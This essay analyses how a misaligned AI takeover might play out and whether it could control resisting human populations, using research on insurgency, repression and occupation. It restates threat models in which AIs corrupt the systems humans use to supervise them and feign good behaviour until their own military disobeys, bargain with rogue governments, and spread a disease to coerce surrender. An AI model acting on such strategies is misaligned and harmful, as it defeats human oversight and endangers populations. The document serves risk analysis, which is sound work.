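An AI could avoid much of this work by getting human governments to do it. Shulman suggested to Patel that AIs might approach countries outside the leading group, such as North Korea, or a great power that had fallen behind. They would offer technology, including some with immediate benefits that the government could verify, in return for workers, server farms and the means to build robots. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept, although he could imagine an AI posing as a human group that wanted to rent some computers.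 Shulman answered that one might hope so, but that the AIs would have plenty of arguments. They could say that they had never elected the officials they were expected to obey, and that it would take little for them to treat their partners well afterwards. A government that refused would also have to worry that another would accept.

An AI that greatly strengthened its allies would need fewer of them. Shulman's example was the American army in its two wars with Iraq. He recalled a casualty ratio of about 100 to 1 in the initial invasions, which he attributed largely to smarter, better-aimed American weapons. He also thought that self-interested human factions might do much of the work of subjugating humanity, as the conquistadors' local allies had done.

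The AI would then have to keep its allies obedient and in power, even though imposed regimes make the violent removal of leaders more likely. Whether it could trust its human deputies is a separate problem, but the French case shows what can happen when a ruler stops trusting them. White describes how Germany let the Vichy government administer the south-east of the country until November 1942, when Germany decided that the Allied forces in North Africa threatened southern France and sent its army in.

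Germany had an army to send, but an AI without one would depend on its allies in a way that Germany never did, and could lose its position if several of them changed their minds at about the same time. An AI with enough robots could dismiss its deputies and rule directly. Case B could therefore be a fairly short stage before one of the other cases.

### An AI that wants only land and materials

In case C the AI can run and rebuild its own industry. Shulman described to Patel a stock of equipment that could make the tools to make further tools, and so eventually regrow a whole industrial base. The equipment could be much less efficient than today's specialised supply chains, as long as it produced more parts than it lost to decay. He called this "a very extreme technological demand", mostly because of the huge supply chains behind chip plants. With 2023 technology the equipment would have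 been very large, and he expected AIs to need more advanced methods to shrink it.

Humans might build a self-sustaining robot industry that an AI could then take over. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which private companies own enough robots by 2029 to do the mining and manufacturing needed to make more robots. Humans control the companies in the story, and the trouble starts when the companies fight their own governments. But if such an industry existed, an AI that got control of it would go straight to case C without passing through case A. The story's dates are illustrative and not much of a guide to when this might happen.

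A self-sufficient AI would not need elections, tax collectors or a friendly successor government. Most of Edelstein's reasons for judging occupations failures would be irrelevant to it. The British settlement of Australia is a closer comparison than the occupation of Haiti, because the settlers mostly wanted land and had much less use for the labour of the people already living there.

Attacks would still be a problem. The Taliban gave the Americans few fixed positions to destroy, but an AI with mines, power lines and factories would have many, and people who wanted to damage them would know where they were. The harm would depend on the layout. An AI that relied on thousands of miles of exposed cable would have to guard it, much as an occupier has to guard territory. An AI with a few compact sites, each able to repair the others, could leave people alone almost everywhere, and an insurgency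 might barely affect it.

The general record of insurgency is therefore still somewhat relevant to case C, but the insurgents would have lost their most reliable weapon. Many past insurgents fought for independence, which people in case C could have in any place the AI didn't want.

### Few people left to govern

A takeover might also leave too few people for an occupation to be needed. In the Redwood Research essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, he would expect about half of the people then alive to die, with a 25 percent chance that everyone would. He calls the essay "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative subject.

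The essay gives three ways in which people might die:

- The growth of the AIs' industry could make the planet uninhabitable, as a side effect. This contributes about 15 percentage points of the 25 percent chance of extinction.
- Killing large numbers of people could make the takeover more likely to succeed, or make it easier to keep power afterwards. If industrial growth didn't cause extinction, this would have a 5 percent chance of doing so, and would kill about a quarter of humanity on average.
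- The AIs could actively want people dead, or want to change them in ways that amount to killing them. The essay considers this unlikely and assigns it about a 4 percent chance of causing extinction.

The estimate for industry would be much higher if keeping people alive took a lot of time or resources. Redwood Research argues that it would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very slight wish to spare humanity could therefore be enough, and Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have one. One reader accepted the reasoning but put that chance no higher than 10 to 15 percent. The final figures deserve little confidence because they depend so heavily on this guess.

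Case D is less likely than not by Greenblatt's estimates. He estimates that humanity survives in 75 percent of takeovers, and that in those an average of about 65 percent of people survive. But the survivors might not resemble an occupied population. The essay mentions that an AI might wreck the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter, and people who relied on the AI for air and food would have very little chance to rebel.

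In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, doubts that an AI could kill everyone. He finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible worries, and writes that human extinction "wouldn't be that easy". The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* answers that humans would lose control first, after which the AI could take as long as it liked.

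That reply depends on the AI keeping control in the meantime, and the argument from failed occupations is that it wouldn't. But Vermeer's doubts don't support that argument much. Extinction requires everyone to die, even in the most remote places. Long before that point, an AI would have no population left to occupy, because a few scattered groups of survivors couldn't run a strike or hide among a larger population.

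### Control that nobody notices changing hands

Case E has no invasion. Kulveit and colleagues called this kind of outcome "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Critch and Tsimerman summarise it as the risk that humanity slowly loses control over large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. In one such story from their own taxonomy, nobody intends harm. Companies hand their correspondence to language models, and robots become common. Politicians begin to rubber-stamp AI advice, and some countries later let AIs hold office. Robots take over most paid work and become the main producers and consumers, so people lose their bargaining power as workers and eventually as voters.

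Until late in the story, nobody has a reason to take up arms, and the new rulers hold their positions legally. Insurgents usually need a grievance and a recognisable enemy, and people in the early stages of case E might have neither. Edelstein's list isn't useful evidence about this, because every occupation on it began with a foreign power taking control, and the inhabitants knew it had.

The story then becomes case D. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, and food runs short. Some humans use violence to try to regain control, and machines that are stronger, smarter and far more numerous quickly kill them. Most of the rest starve. The resistance comes after people have lost their jobs, their votes and most of their income, so they have nothing left to withhold. A population in case A that discovered its situation early would be much better placed to resist.

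Shulman described a deliberate version of this to Patel. The AIs corrupt the systems that people use to supervise them, then behave well while humans build more chip plants and robots, and everything appears to be going very well. People discover the takeover only when they give an order to their largely automated military and it doesn't obey. Whether or not the AIs had intended to take over, by the time people noticed, the AIs would have an industry that no longer needed people.

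### The incentive to stop needing people

The costs that reassure people about case A also give an AI a motive to leave it. Suppose that employing a human worker costs an AI *w* a year in food, housing and whatever else keeps the worker alive and at work. Guarding against strikes and sabotage, and absorbing the damage they do anyway, costs another *s*. A machine that does the same job costs *m*. The AI saves by switching to the machine when

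*m* < *w* + *s*.

Better robots reduce *m*, and more determined resistance raises *s*. If modern populations are very hard for occupiers to control, *s* is high, and we should expect the AI to replace people sooner than it would replace a docile workforce. Human conquerors have rarely been able to replace the people they ruled on any scale. Germany, for example, could not have replaced French workers with machines, however much trouble the French caused.

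The finding that people would be ungovernable is therefore comforting in case A and worrying in case D. If it is right, an AI that depended on people would struggle, but it would also have a strong incentive to stop depending on them.

An AI that replaced human workers would not necessarily kill them. It could ignore them, as in case C, and Redwood Research estimates that letting them live would take very few resources. But resistance would make killing more likely too. The essay argues that killing most people could help an AI that lacked total dominance and felt at least slightly threatened. It also predicts that less powerful AIs would kill a larger share of humanity, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a contribution to the same debate, raises this motive when it asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?"

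The argument is weakest on timing. Until a machine can do a given job, the AI has to rely on people for it, however troublesome they are. Those people could also refuse to build the machines that would replace them, or build them badly. Workers who understood what was happening would have the most leverage at the beginning and ought to use it then. But this is little help if people build the robots for profit, or to keep up with a rival country, before they learn whom the robots obey. Shulman considered such an arms race quite plausible.

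### Bargaining and waiting

An AI that expects an occupation to take a lot of resources might prefer to make a deal with people instead of replacing them. Having workers maintain a power station in return for something they value takes fewer resources than keeping them under guard, and they do the job better. If AI capabilities grow gradually, AIs could gain more from trading with people than from fighting them for a long time. Redwood Research adds that sparing people might help an AI keep human allies during a transition. It also suggests that an impatient AI would be more likely to accept a deal, and would care less about a takeover whose benefits took a long time to arrive.

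An AI in case A could also decide to wait, since it would have little reason to seize power and struggle with millions of resentful workers if humans were going to build a self-sufficient industry anyway. But Shulman pointed out to Patel that people might discover the plot during the delay, or replace the plotters with newer AIs. Some AIs might therefore move early despite the difficulty of controlling the workers.

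How much the delay helps people depends on how they use it. It gives them more time to find out what the AIs want and to correct it. If they use it to build robots that the AIs control, the eventual takeover will be easier and the AIs will have less left to occupy.

Deals are more promising, but they would be very hard to enforce. Shulman noted that an AI's promise of good treatment might be true, but that people would have trouble finding out. If people accept a deal while the AI still needs their labour, and ten years later robots can do everything, the threat of a strike will no longer give the AI a reason to keep its word. Treaties between unequal powers have the same weakness, and the stronger side has often broken them once it could do so at little risk.

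An AI might keep its promise anyway, because it cared slightly about people or needed a reputation for honesty among other AIs it dealt with. If sparing humanity requires as little sacrifice as Redwood Research believes, a weak reason like these could be enough, unless the AIs were in an industrial race in which even a small delay would set them back badly. The terms would also matter a good deal. A promise only to leave people a safe place to live would stay easy to keep, but as robots improved, the AI would be more tempted to break a promise to go on employing people.

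## Restraint and the option to leave

People who think past occupations are no guide to AI usually argue that occupiers lose because they hold back and because they can go home. An AI that had seized the world might neither hold back nor leave.

Shulman used restraint to explain both Vietnam and Afghanistan, but it fits Vietnam badly. American aircraft dropped more than twice the tonnage of bombs on Indochina that the Allies had dropped in all of the Second World War, and much of it landed on South Vietnam, the country the United States was defending. American leaders did hold back by never invading the North or using nuclear weapons, but a lack of firepower was not the problem in the countryside where the insurgents lived.

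### Bombing in Vietnam

Political scientists distinguish selective violence, which targets civilians for what they did, from indiscriminate violence, which hits them regardless. Bombing a village is mostly indiscriminate. The American military kept unusually good records of which villages it bombed and who controlled each one afterwards.

Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas (2011) used these records in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* to follow thousands of South Vietnamese hamlets through part of 1969. They found that bombing shifted control towards the Vietcong. The shift persisted when they compared similar hamlets and used other statistical methods to address the possibility that the Americans had bombed places the government was already losing.

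In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found a cleaner way to isolate the effect of bombing in Vietnam. The US military used a computer to combine the answers to many questions about each hamlet into a security score, then rounded it to a whole grade. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were practically identical to those just above it, but they got worse grades and, on average, more air strikes. Comparing the two groups showed that bombing made the Vietcong more active, both militarily and politically, and weakened local government. Going from no strikes to the average number raised the chance that a hamlet had a guerrilla squad by more than 20 percentage points.

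They also compared villages along the border between two military regions, one where the Marines put more emphasis on winning people over and one where the Army relied on overwhelming firepower. Insurgent attacks were probably more common on the Army's side, and attitudes towards the Americans were worse. This comparison is less convincing than the first because the two services differed in other ways, but it supports the same conclusion.

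### Shelling in Chechnya

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Russia's second war in Chechnya. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, examined 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005. About 71 percent came from a base whose standard practice was to fire at random times, without waiting for any sign of the enemy. The rest came from a base where soldiers fired mainly because they were drunk or had made a mistake. The choice of village was therefore close to random and had little to do with how rebellious it was.

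Lyall matched each shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled, then counted insurgent attacks in both over the 90 days before and after the strike. The average fell from 2.11 attacks to 1.50 in the shelled villages, and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the comparison villages. The shelling therefore seems to have reduced attacks by about 24 percent. He also checked whether the insurgents had simply moved to nearby villages, and found no significant effect on those within about five kilometres.

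Lyall suggests that shelling innocent people could reduce attacks by showing villagers that the insurgents can't protect them. Some will blame the insurgents for drawing the fire, and may ask them to stop attacking or even organise against them. Heavier violence can also drive away the people who feed and hide the insurgents. Lyall quotes a Vietcong official who said of the shelling of one province in the Mekong Delta that people hated the Americans "but they are also frightened", and so moved to government-run camps.

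Lyall also shows how easily a historian can misread such evidence. After German troops razed the Russian village of Liakhovo in the Second World War, the number of partisan bands in the surrounding region rose from 39 to 74. Existing bands had split in half because German violence made it too dangerous to gather in large groups, but the increase looks like a backlash. Memoirs mislead in a similar way, because people who joined a rebellion after losing a relative tell their stories far more often than people who thought about joining but stayed at home.

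Lyall's study depends on the shelling being random, but a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that, judging by American army practice, such fire is hard to describe as truly random. Lyall partly addresses this objection by pairing villages with similar terrain, populations and recent histories of attacks. The 90-day window is a bigger limitation. First attacks were most likely within two weeks of a strike and did not become more likely later in the window, but the count would miss anyone who waited a year to take revenge or took it in another part of Chechnya. Lyall warns against using these results to draw conclusions about who wins wars. He adds that Russia never tried to win people over in Chechnya, so nobody can say whether a gentler approach would have worked better.

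### Repression past a threshold

Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, offers a way to reconcile Vietnam with Chechnya. Moderate repression angers people and makes it unsafe to stay neutral, so many decide they might as well join the rebels. Extreme repression removes the rebels' supporters faster than the rebels can replace them, and everyone else decides that the government is the safer side, even if it has killed more innocent people. More violence feeds the rebellion up to some threshold, beyond which it starts to suppress it.

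The threshold depends on how well each side can aim. Zhukov writes that "Violence is a substitute for information." Suppose a fraction *r* of the rebels' shots hit supporters of the government, and a fraction *g* of the government's shots hit supporters of the rebels. To do as much damage as it suffers, the government has to fire *r*/*g* times as often as the rebels do. In Zhukov's example, *r* is 3/4 and *g* is 1/4, so if the rebels fire 100 bullets, the government has to fire 300, and 225 of those miss the people it is trying to punish.

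Zhukov tested this on Chechnya, using monthly records from 14 districts between 2000 and 2012. In an average district, a month without government violence was followed by fewer than one rebel attack the next month. A month with 100 government operations was followed by about 18 attacks, and a month with 250 by fewer than one. He then looked at 71 countries in four datasets. In 60 to 96 percent of countries, depending on the dataset and the statistical method, attacks rose and then fell as repression increased.

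The rising part of this curve is much better established than the falling part. The average Chechen district had only 17 government operations a month, and very few had close to 250. One of Zhukov's two models predicts 297 rebel attacks a month just before the threshold, although no district in the data had more than 64. Estimates for extreme repression therefore rely on a few unusual months and a lot of extrapolation. The theory is also hard to refute, because whenever repression fails, a supporter can say the government should have used more.

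Zhukov's results are also in some tension with Lyall's, though both studied Chechnya in overlapping years. In Lyall's study, a single shelling appeared to reduce insurgent violence from a village, while in Zhukov's, moderate government violence appeared to increase it across a district. Zhukov counted arrests, sweeps and assassinations as well as shelling, and people may react differently to a raid by soldiers they can identify than to a shell from a distant base. The angriest villagers may also have gone to fight elsewhere in the district, too far away for Lyall's check on neighbouring villages to detect.

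Zhukov compared conflicts by whether the government had ratified the main international treaty on civil and political rights before the conflict began. This comparison bears directly on restraint, but it is weak evidence because the results depend so much on the choice of model. In one model, repression only ever inflamed resistance in 40 percent of the cases with ratification and in 2 percent of those without it. That difference looks like strong support for Shulman, since governments bound by law seem to stop short of the threshold. In the other model, the figures were 4 percent and 3 percent.

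### When states kill civilians on a large scale

Governments often abandon restraint when a war goes badly. *Draining the Sea* (Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay, 2004) studied 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000. Mass killing, defined as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 civilians within five years, was much more common in guerrilla wars than in others. Among guerrilla wars, it was most likely when the rebels had a lot of popular support or seriously threatened the government. Killing civilians was often a deliberate strategy for governments that couldn't find the guerrillas and so attacked the people feeding them.

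This study explains when rulers turn to mass killing but doesn't show that it works. It also shows why simply comparing brutal and gentle rulers would be misleading. If rulers become brutal mainly when they are already in trouble, brutality will be associated with defeat even where it helped them.

In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Downes argues that states attack civilians when they become desperate to win or to reduce their own losses, and also when they want to annex land whose inhabitants they regard as a threat. Democracies do this as well. So the scruples of modern occupiers only partly protect civilians, because those scruples tend to weaken as the occupiers' losses rise.

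In a separate article, *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (2007), Downes concludes that such violence can defeat an insurgency if the rebels' population and the territory are small and the rebels have no outside help. His main case is the Boer War, in which the British burned farms and moved the families of Boer fighters into camps. About 28,000 Boers, mostly children, died in the camps, and many thousands of black Africans died in separate ones. The fighters surrendered in 1902. At the peak, Britain had roughly as many soldiers in South Africa as there were Boers in the two republics it was fighting.

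An AI ruling the world would meet only one of these three conditions. No foreign power would be left to help the rebels, unless there were rival AIs. But the AI would have to control about eight billion people across every continent. To reach the British ratio in South Africa, it would need billions of machines able to do a soldier's work, not counting AIs that existed only as software.

### The Soviet war in Afghanistan

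The Soviet Union tried to hold Afghanistan with very little restraint and failed. Its aircraft bombed villages, its troops destroyed crops and irrigation channels, and mines made farmland unusable for years. Estimates of the number of Afghans killed vary widely, but many are around one million. More than five million fled to Pakistan and Iran, out of a prewar population of perhaps 15 million. Soviet newspapers could not criticise the war for most of its length, and voters could not replace the government. The Soviet Union withdrew after ten years, when about 15,000 of its own troops had died.

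The Soviet war in Afghanistan is a problem for the view that occupiers lose because of restraint. The Soviet army may still have used too little force to win, since it rarely had many more than 100,000 troops there and left much of the countryside to the rebels. But it also killed around one million people, and few rulers have ever shown less restraint than that.

A more helpful comparison is the Soviet Union's own campaign against insurgents in Western Ukraine from 1944 to 1954 (Zhukov 2012), which it won. That campaign lasted as long as the war in Afghanistan and was also brutal, with mass deportations. But the Ukrainian insurgents got very little help from abroad and had no safe country to retreat to, whereas the Afghans had bases in Pakistan and a steady supply of American, Saudi and Chinese weapons. The Soviets had also annexed Western Ukraine and meant to keep it, while in Afghanistan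 they were supporting a client government and could leave without giving up any of their own territory.

Restraint can't explain the difference between these outcomes, but foreign help and the option to leave might. Of the two, foreign help has weaker evidence in Zhukov's later study of 71 countries, where the typical threshold was about the same whether or not the rebels had help from abroad. This surprising result may reflect a crude measure, which counts a shipment of rifles the same as a sanctuary for a million refugees.

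Other ruthless rulers have done better, at least for a time. Russia faced more than 20 insurgencies in the last century and suppressed the vast majority, according to an article on the military affairs website War on the Rocks. The article also cited Syria's Bashar al-Assad, who had slaughtered civilians and, when it was published, was still in power against expectations. In late 2024, after 13 years of war, his army fell apart in less than two weeks, while Russia was busy in Ukraine and his Lebanese allies had just suffered heavy losses. Brutality had kept him in power only as long as his allies were willing to help him and his soldiers were willing to fight.

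### What a ruler without scruples would gain

An AI with no scruples could use methods that most occupiers rule out. If Zhukov is right, its main advantage would be the ability to skip the moderate repression that makes people angry and go straight to extreme repression. Human governments usually escalate in steps because their laws, allies or consciences hold them back, and they may spend years at levels of repression that drive people to join the rebels. Zhukov describes governments in these wars as having an incentive "to repress massively or not at all".

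If the AI still needed human workers, extreme repression could harm its own interests. Shelling a town full of chip engineers might well reduce attacks over the following 90 days, but it would also kill engineers the AI needed. A self-sufficient AI would lose less from repression, but it would also gain less, because it would only need to stop people who threatened its sites.

Violence also controls people only if obeying keeps them safe. Zhukov writes that a ruler has to show that it can tell people who comply from people who don't. Otherwise, fear gives nobody a reason to obey, and joining the rebels may be no more dangerous than staying at home. Shulman described to Patel one way an AI could meet this condition. It could release a disease after developing the countermeasures, and protect only those who surrendered. He thought that a large number of people, and perhaps whole states, might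 surrender once they saw others dying while those who had given in survived. The AI wouldn't need to know who the rebels were, because people would have to come forward to be saved. But some of them could surrender, accept the protection and go on resisting in secret.

Much of this research also assumes that civilians have another side to join. Zhukov (2026) distinguishes the violence of armed conflicts from state repression, in which the government has no organised armed rival competing for the same people. Many Vietnamese villagers who lost their homes to American bombs could turn to the Vietcong, who had weapons, food and a government in waiting. After a complete AI takeover there might be no such organisation, so people just as angry as the villagers would have nobody to turn to for protection. The backlash that the Vietnam studies found would probably be weaker then, but it is hard to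 estimate how much weaker from wars in which the rebels were well organised.

Ruthlessness would therefore help an AI, but less than Shulman implied when he attributed the American defeats to restraint. It helps most against a small, isolated population that the ruler doesn't need.

### Why the stronger side gives up

The other common explanation for failed occupations is that the occupier can go home. Andrew Mack gave the classic version in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). He noticed that insurgents in colonial wars almost never defeated the occupying army, and often didn't need to. The insurgents saw the war as a matter of survival, but the occupier's people had no reason to, because the insurgents couldn't invade their homeland. As deaths and expenses mounted over the years, people in the stronger country began to argue about whether the war was worth fighting. The insurgents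 won if they could keep going until that argument led to withdrawal.

Mack's explanation implies that an insurgency's weakness can help it. If the Vietcong had been able to bomb California, Americans would probably have been far more determined to beat them.

An AI that would be shut down if it lost control would have as much at stake as the people it ruled, so Mack's asymmetry would disappear. It might also care less about casualties. Shulman told Patel that training constantly creates and destroys copies of an AI, so the goals that survive training probably don't include much concern for any one copy. If he is right, losing copies would not wear down an AI's will the way soldiers' deaths wear down a public's.

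But an occupier's army can tire of a war as well as its public. Portugal was a dictatorship when it fought insurgents in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea, so its government didn't have to worry about elections. In 1974, after 13 years of war, its own army officers overthrew it and gave up the colonies. Governments that couldn't leave have also lost. Rhodesia's white minority government had no mother country to withdraw to, and still conceded majority rule after a long guerrilla war. Many of the modern governments in Lyall and Wilson's data were also fighting on their own soil, and modern incumbents overall won only about a third of their wars. If incumbents lost only because they had the option to leave, governments without that option should have won much more often than that.

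Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) proposed a rival explanation in *How the Weak Win Wars*. He objected that a difference in interests can't explain why the stronger side usually wins, as it did in about 71 percent of the unequal wars he counted between 1800 and 1998. The weaker side's share of victories did rise, from 12 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55 percent after 1950. He argued that the outcome depends on the combination of strategies the two sides use. Each side can fight directly, by attacking or defending with its armed forces, or indirectly, by targeting the other side's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war. The stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, meaning systematic violence against civilians and other violations of the laws of war.

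| | Weaker side fights in the open | Weaker side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side attacks enemy forces** | Stronger side favoured | Weaker side favoured |
| **Stronger side attacks civilians** | Weaker side favoured | Stronger side favoured |

The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which the two sides' approaches matched, while the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which they differed. Mismatched wars tend to drag on because each side avoids the other's strength. Arreguín-Toft argues that this delay gives the stronger side's public time to lose patience. Mack's asymmetry of interests therefore still matters, but mostly in wars that the stronger side has failed to win quickly.

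His scheme suggests that people resisting a ruthless AI would have poor odds. Brutality against guerrillas is one of the combinations that favour the stronger side, and even in a mismatched war, the delay would help the rebels only if the AI eventually lost patience. But the scheme simplifies a great deal. Armies often change strategy during a war, so a researcher has to decide which one to count. The scheme also fails to predict the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan, where it would have favoured the Soviets because they used brutality against guerrillas.

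### When ruling stopped paying

In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, MacDonald (2013) attributes the long fall in incumbents' win rates to the politics around these wars, arguing that the wars themselves changed less. Other researchers attribute the fall to changes in armies or to more determined or better-armed insurgents. Nineteenth-century colonial rulers had strong political will, and other powers mostly left them alone. They could find local people to work with and choose which battles to fight and when. All this gave them time to recover from setbacks. In the twentieth century, their publics were apathetic, the superpowers were hostile, collaborators were disappearing and they had fewer choices. Colonial rule had become less profitable and less legitimate, so defending it made less sense.

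If MacDonald is right, the modern failure rate reflects the decline of a particular institution. It would then be unsurprising, and weak evidence about other ways of controlling a population. An AI's prospects would depend on which of the colonial rulers' advantages it had.

An AI would presumably have the will to keep control, and after a complete takeover there would be no hostile superpower to arm its enemies. Whether people would collaborate with it is harder to predict. If it tried to govern everyone, the advantage it would most clearly lack is the freedom to choose which places to hold. Britain could invade Afghanistan in 1839, retreat after a disaster three years later, and concentrate on India. An AI that wanted to rule the whole world would have to hold every difficult place at the same time, and rebels everywhere could act together.

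An AI that wanted only certain sites would regain the option to leave, since it could abandon a hostile region and return years later or never. But its departure would do little for the people who had driven it out unless they could stop it from growing stronger elsewhere. When the Americans left Vietnam, by contrast, the Vietnamese got their country back, and the United States had no plan to return with better weapons.

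MacDonald's emphasis on profit raises a further difficulty for both sides of the debate. Colonial rulers left partly because staying was no longer worth it compared with going home. An AI would have different options. If it found governing people unprofitable, it might stop, but it would still own the mines and power stations.

### Outlasting the ruler

The wars below took similar amounts of time to win and to lose. The Soviet and Russian dates come from Zhukov.

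| Ruler and place | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union in Western Ukraine, 1944–54 | 10 | The insurgency was defeated; Soviet rule lasted until 1991 |
| France in Algeria, 1954–62 | 8 | France withdrew |
| Portugal in Angola, 1961–74 | 13 | Portuguese officers overthrew their own government |
| United States in South Vietnam, 1965–73 | 8 | American troops withdrew; Saigon fell in 1975 |
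| Soviet Union in Afghanistan, 1979–89 | 10 | Soviet troops withdrew; the client government fell in 1992 |
| Russia in Chechnya, 1999–2009 | 10 | Russia regained control |
| United States in Afghanistan, 2001–21 | 20 | American troops withdrew as the Taliban took over |

A decade of resistance therefore doesn't necessarily mean the ruler is losing. The outcome depends on what changes during that decade. In Algeria and Afghanistan, the occupier became less willing to keep fighting. In Western Ukraine, the insurgents ran out of people while the Soviet state rebuilt itself after the Second World War.

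The technology of these rulers changed fairly slowly. A rifle from the 1980s was still a useful weapon in Afghanistan in 2021. If AI made history run 10 to 100 times faster, as Kokotajlo supposed in the exchange about soft takeoff, insurgents who held out for ten years would face an enemy that had made the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 years of progress at the old rate. Their rifles would probably be useless by then. Shulman suggested to Patel that automated industry might be able to build an army stronger than humanity's within months. Both forecasts are speculative, and mines and factories can't grow as fast as software improves, but delay would favour the ruler even if the forecasts were only roughly right.

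A simple model shows when it would. Suppose that an AI has *K* machines. Each year it builds new ones equal to a fraction *b* of its stock and loses a fraction *d* to wear, while people destroy another *R*. The stock changes each year by

(*b* − *d*)*K* − *R*.

People can stop the growth only if they destroy more than (*b* − *d*)*K* machines a year. If the AI starts with 10 million machines and would otherwise grow by half each year, they have to destroy 5 million in the first year. If they wait five years, it will have about 76 million, and they will have to destroy 38 million a year to keep the number steady. Successful insurgencies have usually spent their first few years recruiting and hiding, and one that did so here would fall further behind each year. The resistance would have almost no hope of outlasting such a ruler by fighting unless it could hit something the growth depended on,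 such as the only plant that made a vital part.

But if the AI can't build machines without human labour and people refuse to provide it, *b* is zero and the stock of machines shrinks even if nobody attacks it. If a fifth of the machines fail each year, about half are left after three years and about a tenth after ten. On these figures, people would have to hold out for roughly as long as the Ukrainians, Algerians and Afghans did, and being patient wouldn't help the AI.

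Some of the AI's equipment would fail much sooner. A large transformer can last for decades, but a gas-fired power station needs fuel every day, and somebody has to repair the lines after each storm. A general strike might black out most server farms within weeks. The strikers would lose power too. Cities need electricity to pump water, and most have only a few days' food in their shops. The AI could shut down most of its servers to save wear and power, keep a few running on solar panels, and store copies of itself on disks that need no electricity. People can't do anything like this, so they would probably begin to suffer before the AI did.

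The strikers would do better if they could live without the system they were shutting down. Farmers with their own wells and seed could hold out for years, as rural insurgents often have, but most people now live in towns. Much would depend on whether anyone had prepared and whether the strikers could restart some power stations for their own use without also supplying the AI.

People can also outlast a ruler without fighting it. The Ukrainian insurgency was over by 1954, but Ukraine became independent 37 years later, when the Soviet state broke up for reasons that had little to do with guerrillas. In Chechnya, revolt returned in the 1990s after two centuries of repression, including the deportation of much of the population. Zhukov concludes that a ruler who wins through repression has to maintain the capacity for it, because reducing that capacity gives the next challenger an opportunity.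 Human regimes do tend to reduce it, because leaders die and their successors may have different ideas or want to spend the money on something else.

An AI might never relax its control, because it wouldn't grow old and watching people could take so few resources that it had no reason to stop. People waiting for it to collapse would then be relying on some internal failure, such as a split among its copies, and would have to survive as a people until that happened.

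## Finding the people who resist

An AI that could watch people without tiring would still have to work out which of them were resisting. Political scientists call this the identification problem. Soldiers in a conventional war can recognise the enemy by uniform and position, but insurgents live among civilians, dress like them and often hold ordinary jobs. A ruler that can't tell insurgents from civilians has to leave the insurgents alone or punish people more or less at random, which can drive more people to rebel.

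The forecast Shulman gave Patel depends heavily on AI finding resisters through people's own phones and cameras. No ruler has been able to watch everyone this way, but several have managed part of it.

### What civilians know

Neighbours are the people most likely to know who planted a bomb. In *Small Wars, Big Data*, Shapiro, Berman and Felter treat modern wars against insurgents as struggles over people and what they know, more than over territory. A review of the book in the Dutch military journal *Militaire Spectator* describes their model as a three-player game in which the government and the rebels fight each other while civilians decide whether to give the government information. The government can influence that decision by providing services.

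In the model that Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) explain in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, civilians decide whether to inform on rebels by weighing their political sympathies, the services they get, the harm rebel attacks do to them, and the risk that rebels will punish informers. Rebels can therefore attack only up to the point where a typical civilian would start to talk. That limit on attacks falls if government forces harm fewer bystanders, or if rebels become less able to find and punish informers. A villager who dislikes the government may still report a bomb if it is on the road his children take to school and nobody will find out that he called.

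An AI ruler would probably have few sympathisers, but the model doesn't require people to like their ruler. The AI could offer medicine or food and protect those who helped it. However, one common motive for informing, the desire to stop attacks that endanger local people, might be weaker. Insurgents' bombs often kill locals, whereas an attack on a robot or a power line may harm nobody nearby unless the AI retaliates.

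### Two divisions in Iraq

Lyall and Wilson argue that armies lost much of this information when they mechanised. Until the First World War, soldiers on campaign bought, requisitioned or stole most of their food and fodder from the people around them. These armies were often brutal, but they learned local languages and feuds, which helped them recruit informers and choose whom to punish. A modern army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and needs many of its soldiers to run its vehicles. It meets fewer local people and learns less from them, so it punishes more innocent people, who may then turn to the insurgents for safety.

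For wars after 1945, they estimate that going from the least to the most mechanised army reduced an incumbent's chance of victory by 61 percent. The confidence interval runs from 3 to 116 percent, and a probability can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the estimate is better evidence that mechanisation lowers the chance of victory than of how much it does. They also found that states with helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while states without them won 41 of 103. But states may send helicopters mainly to wars they are already finding difficult.

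To look for the mechanism itself, they compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004.

| | 101st Air Assault Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Iraqis in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Patrols a day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles (by a task force of 35,000 that included the division) |
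| Arrests a day | 11 | 33 |
| Attacks a day | 5 | The most of any US Army division; the average was about 25 |
| Soldiers lost | 84 | 34 |

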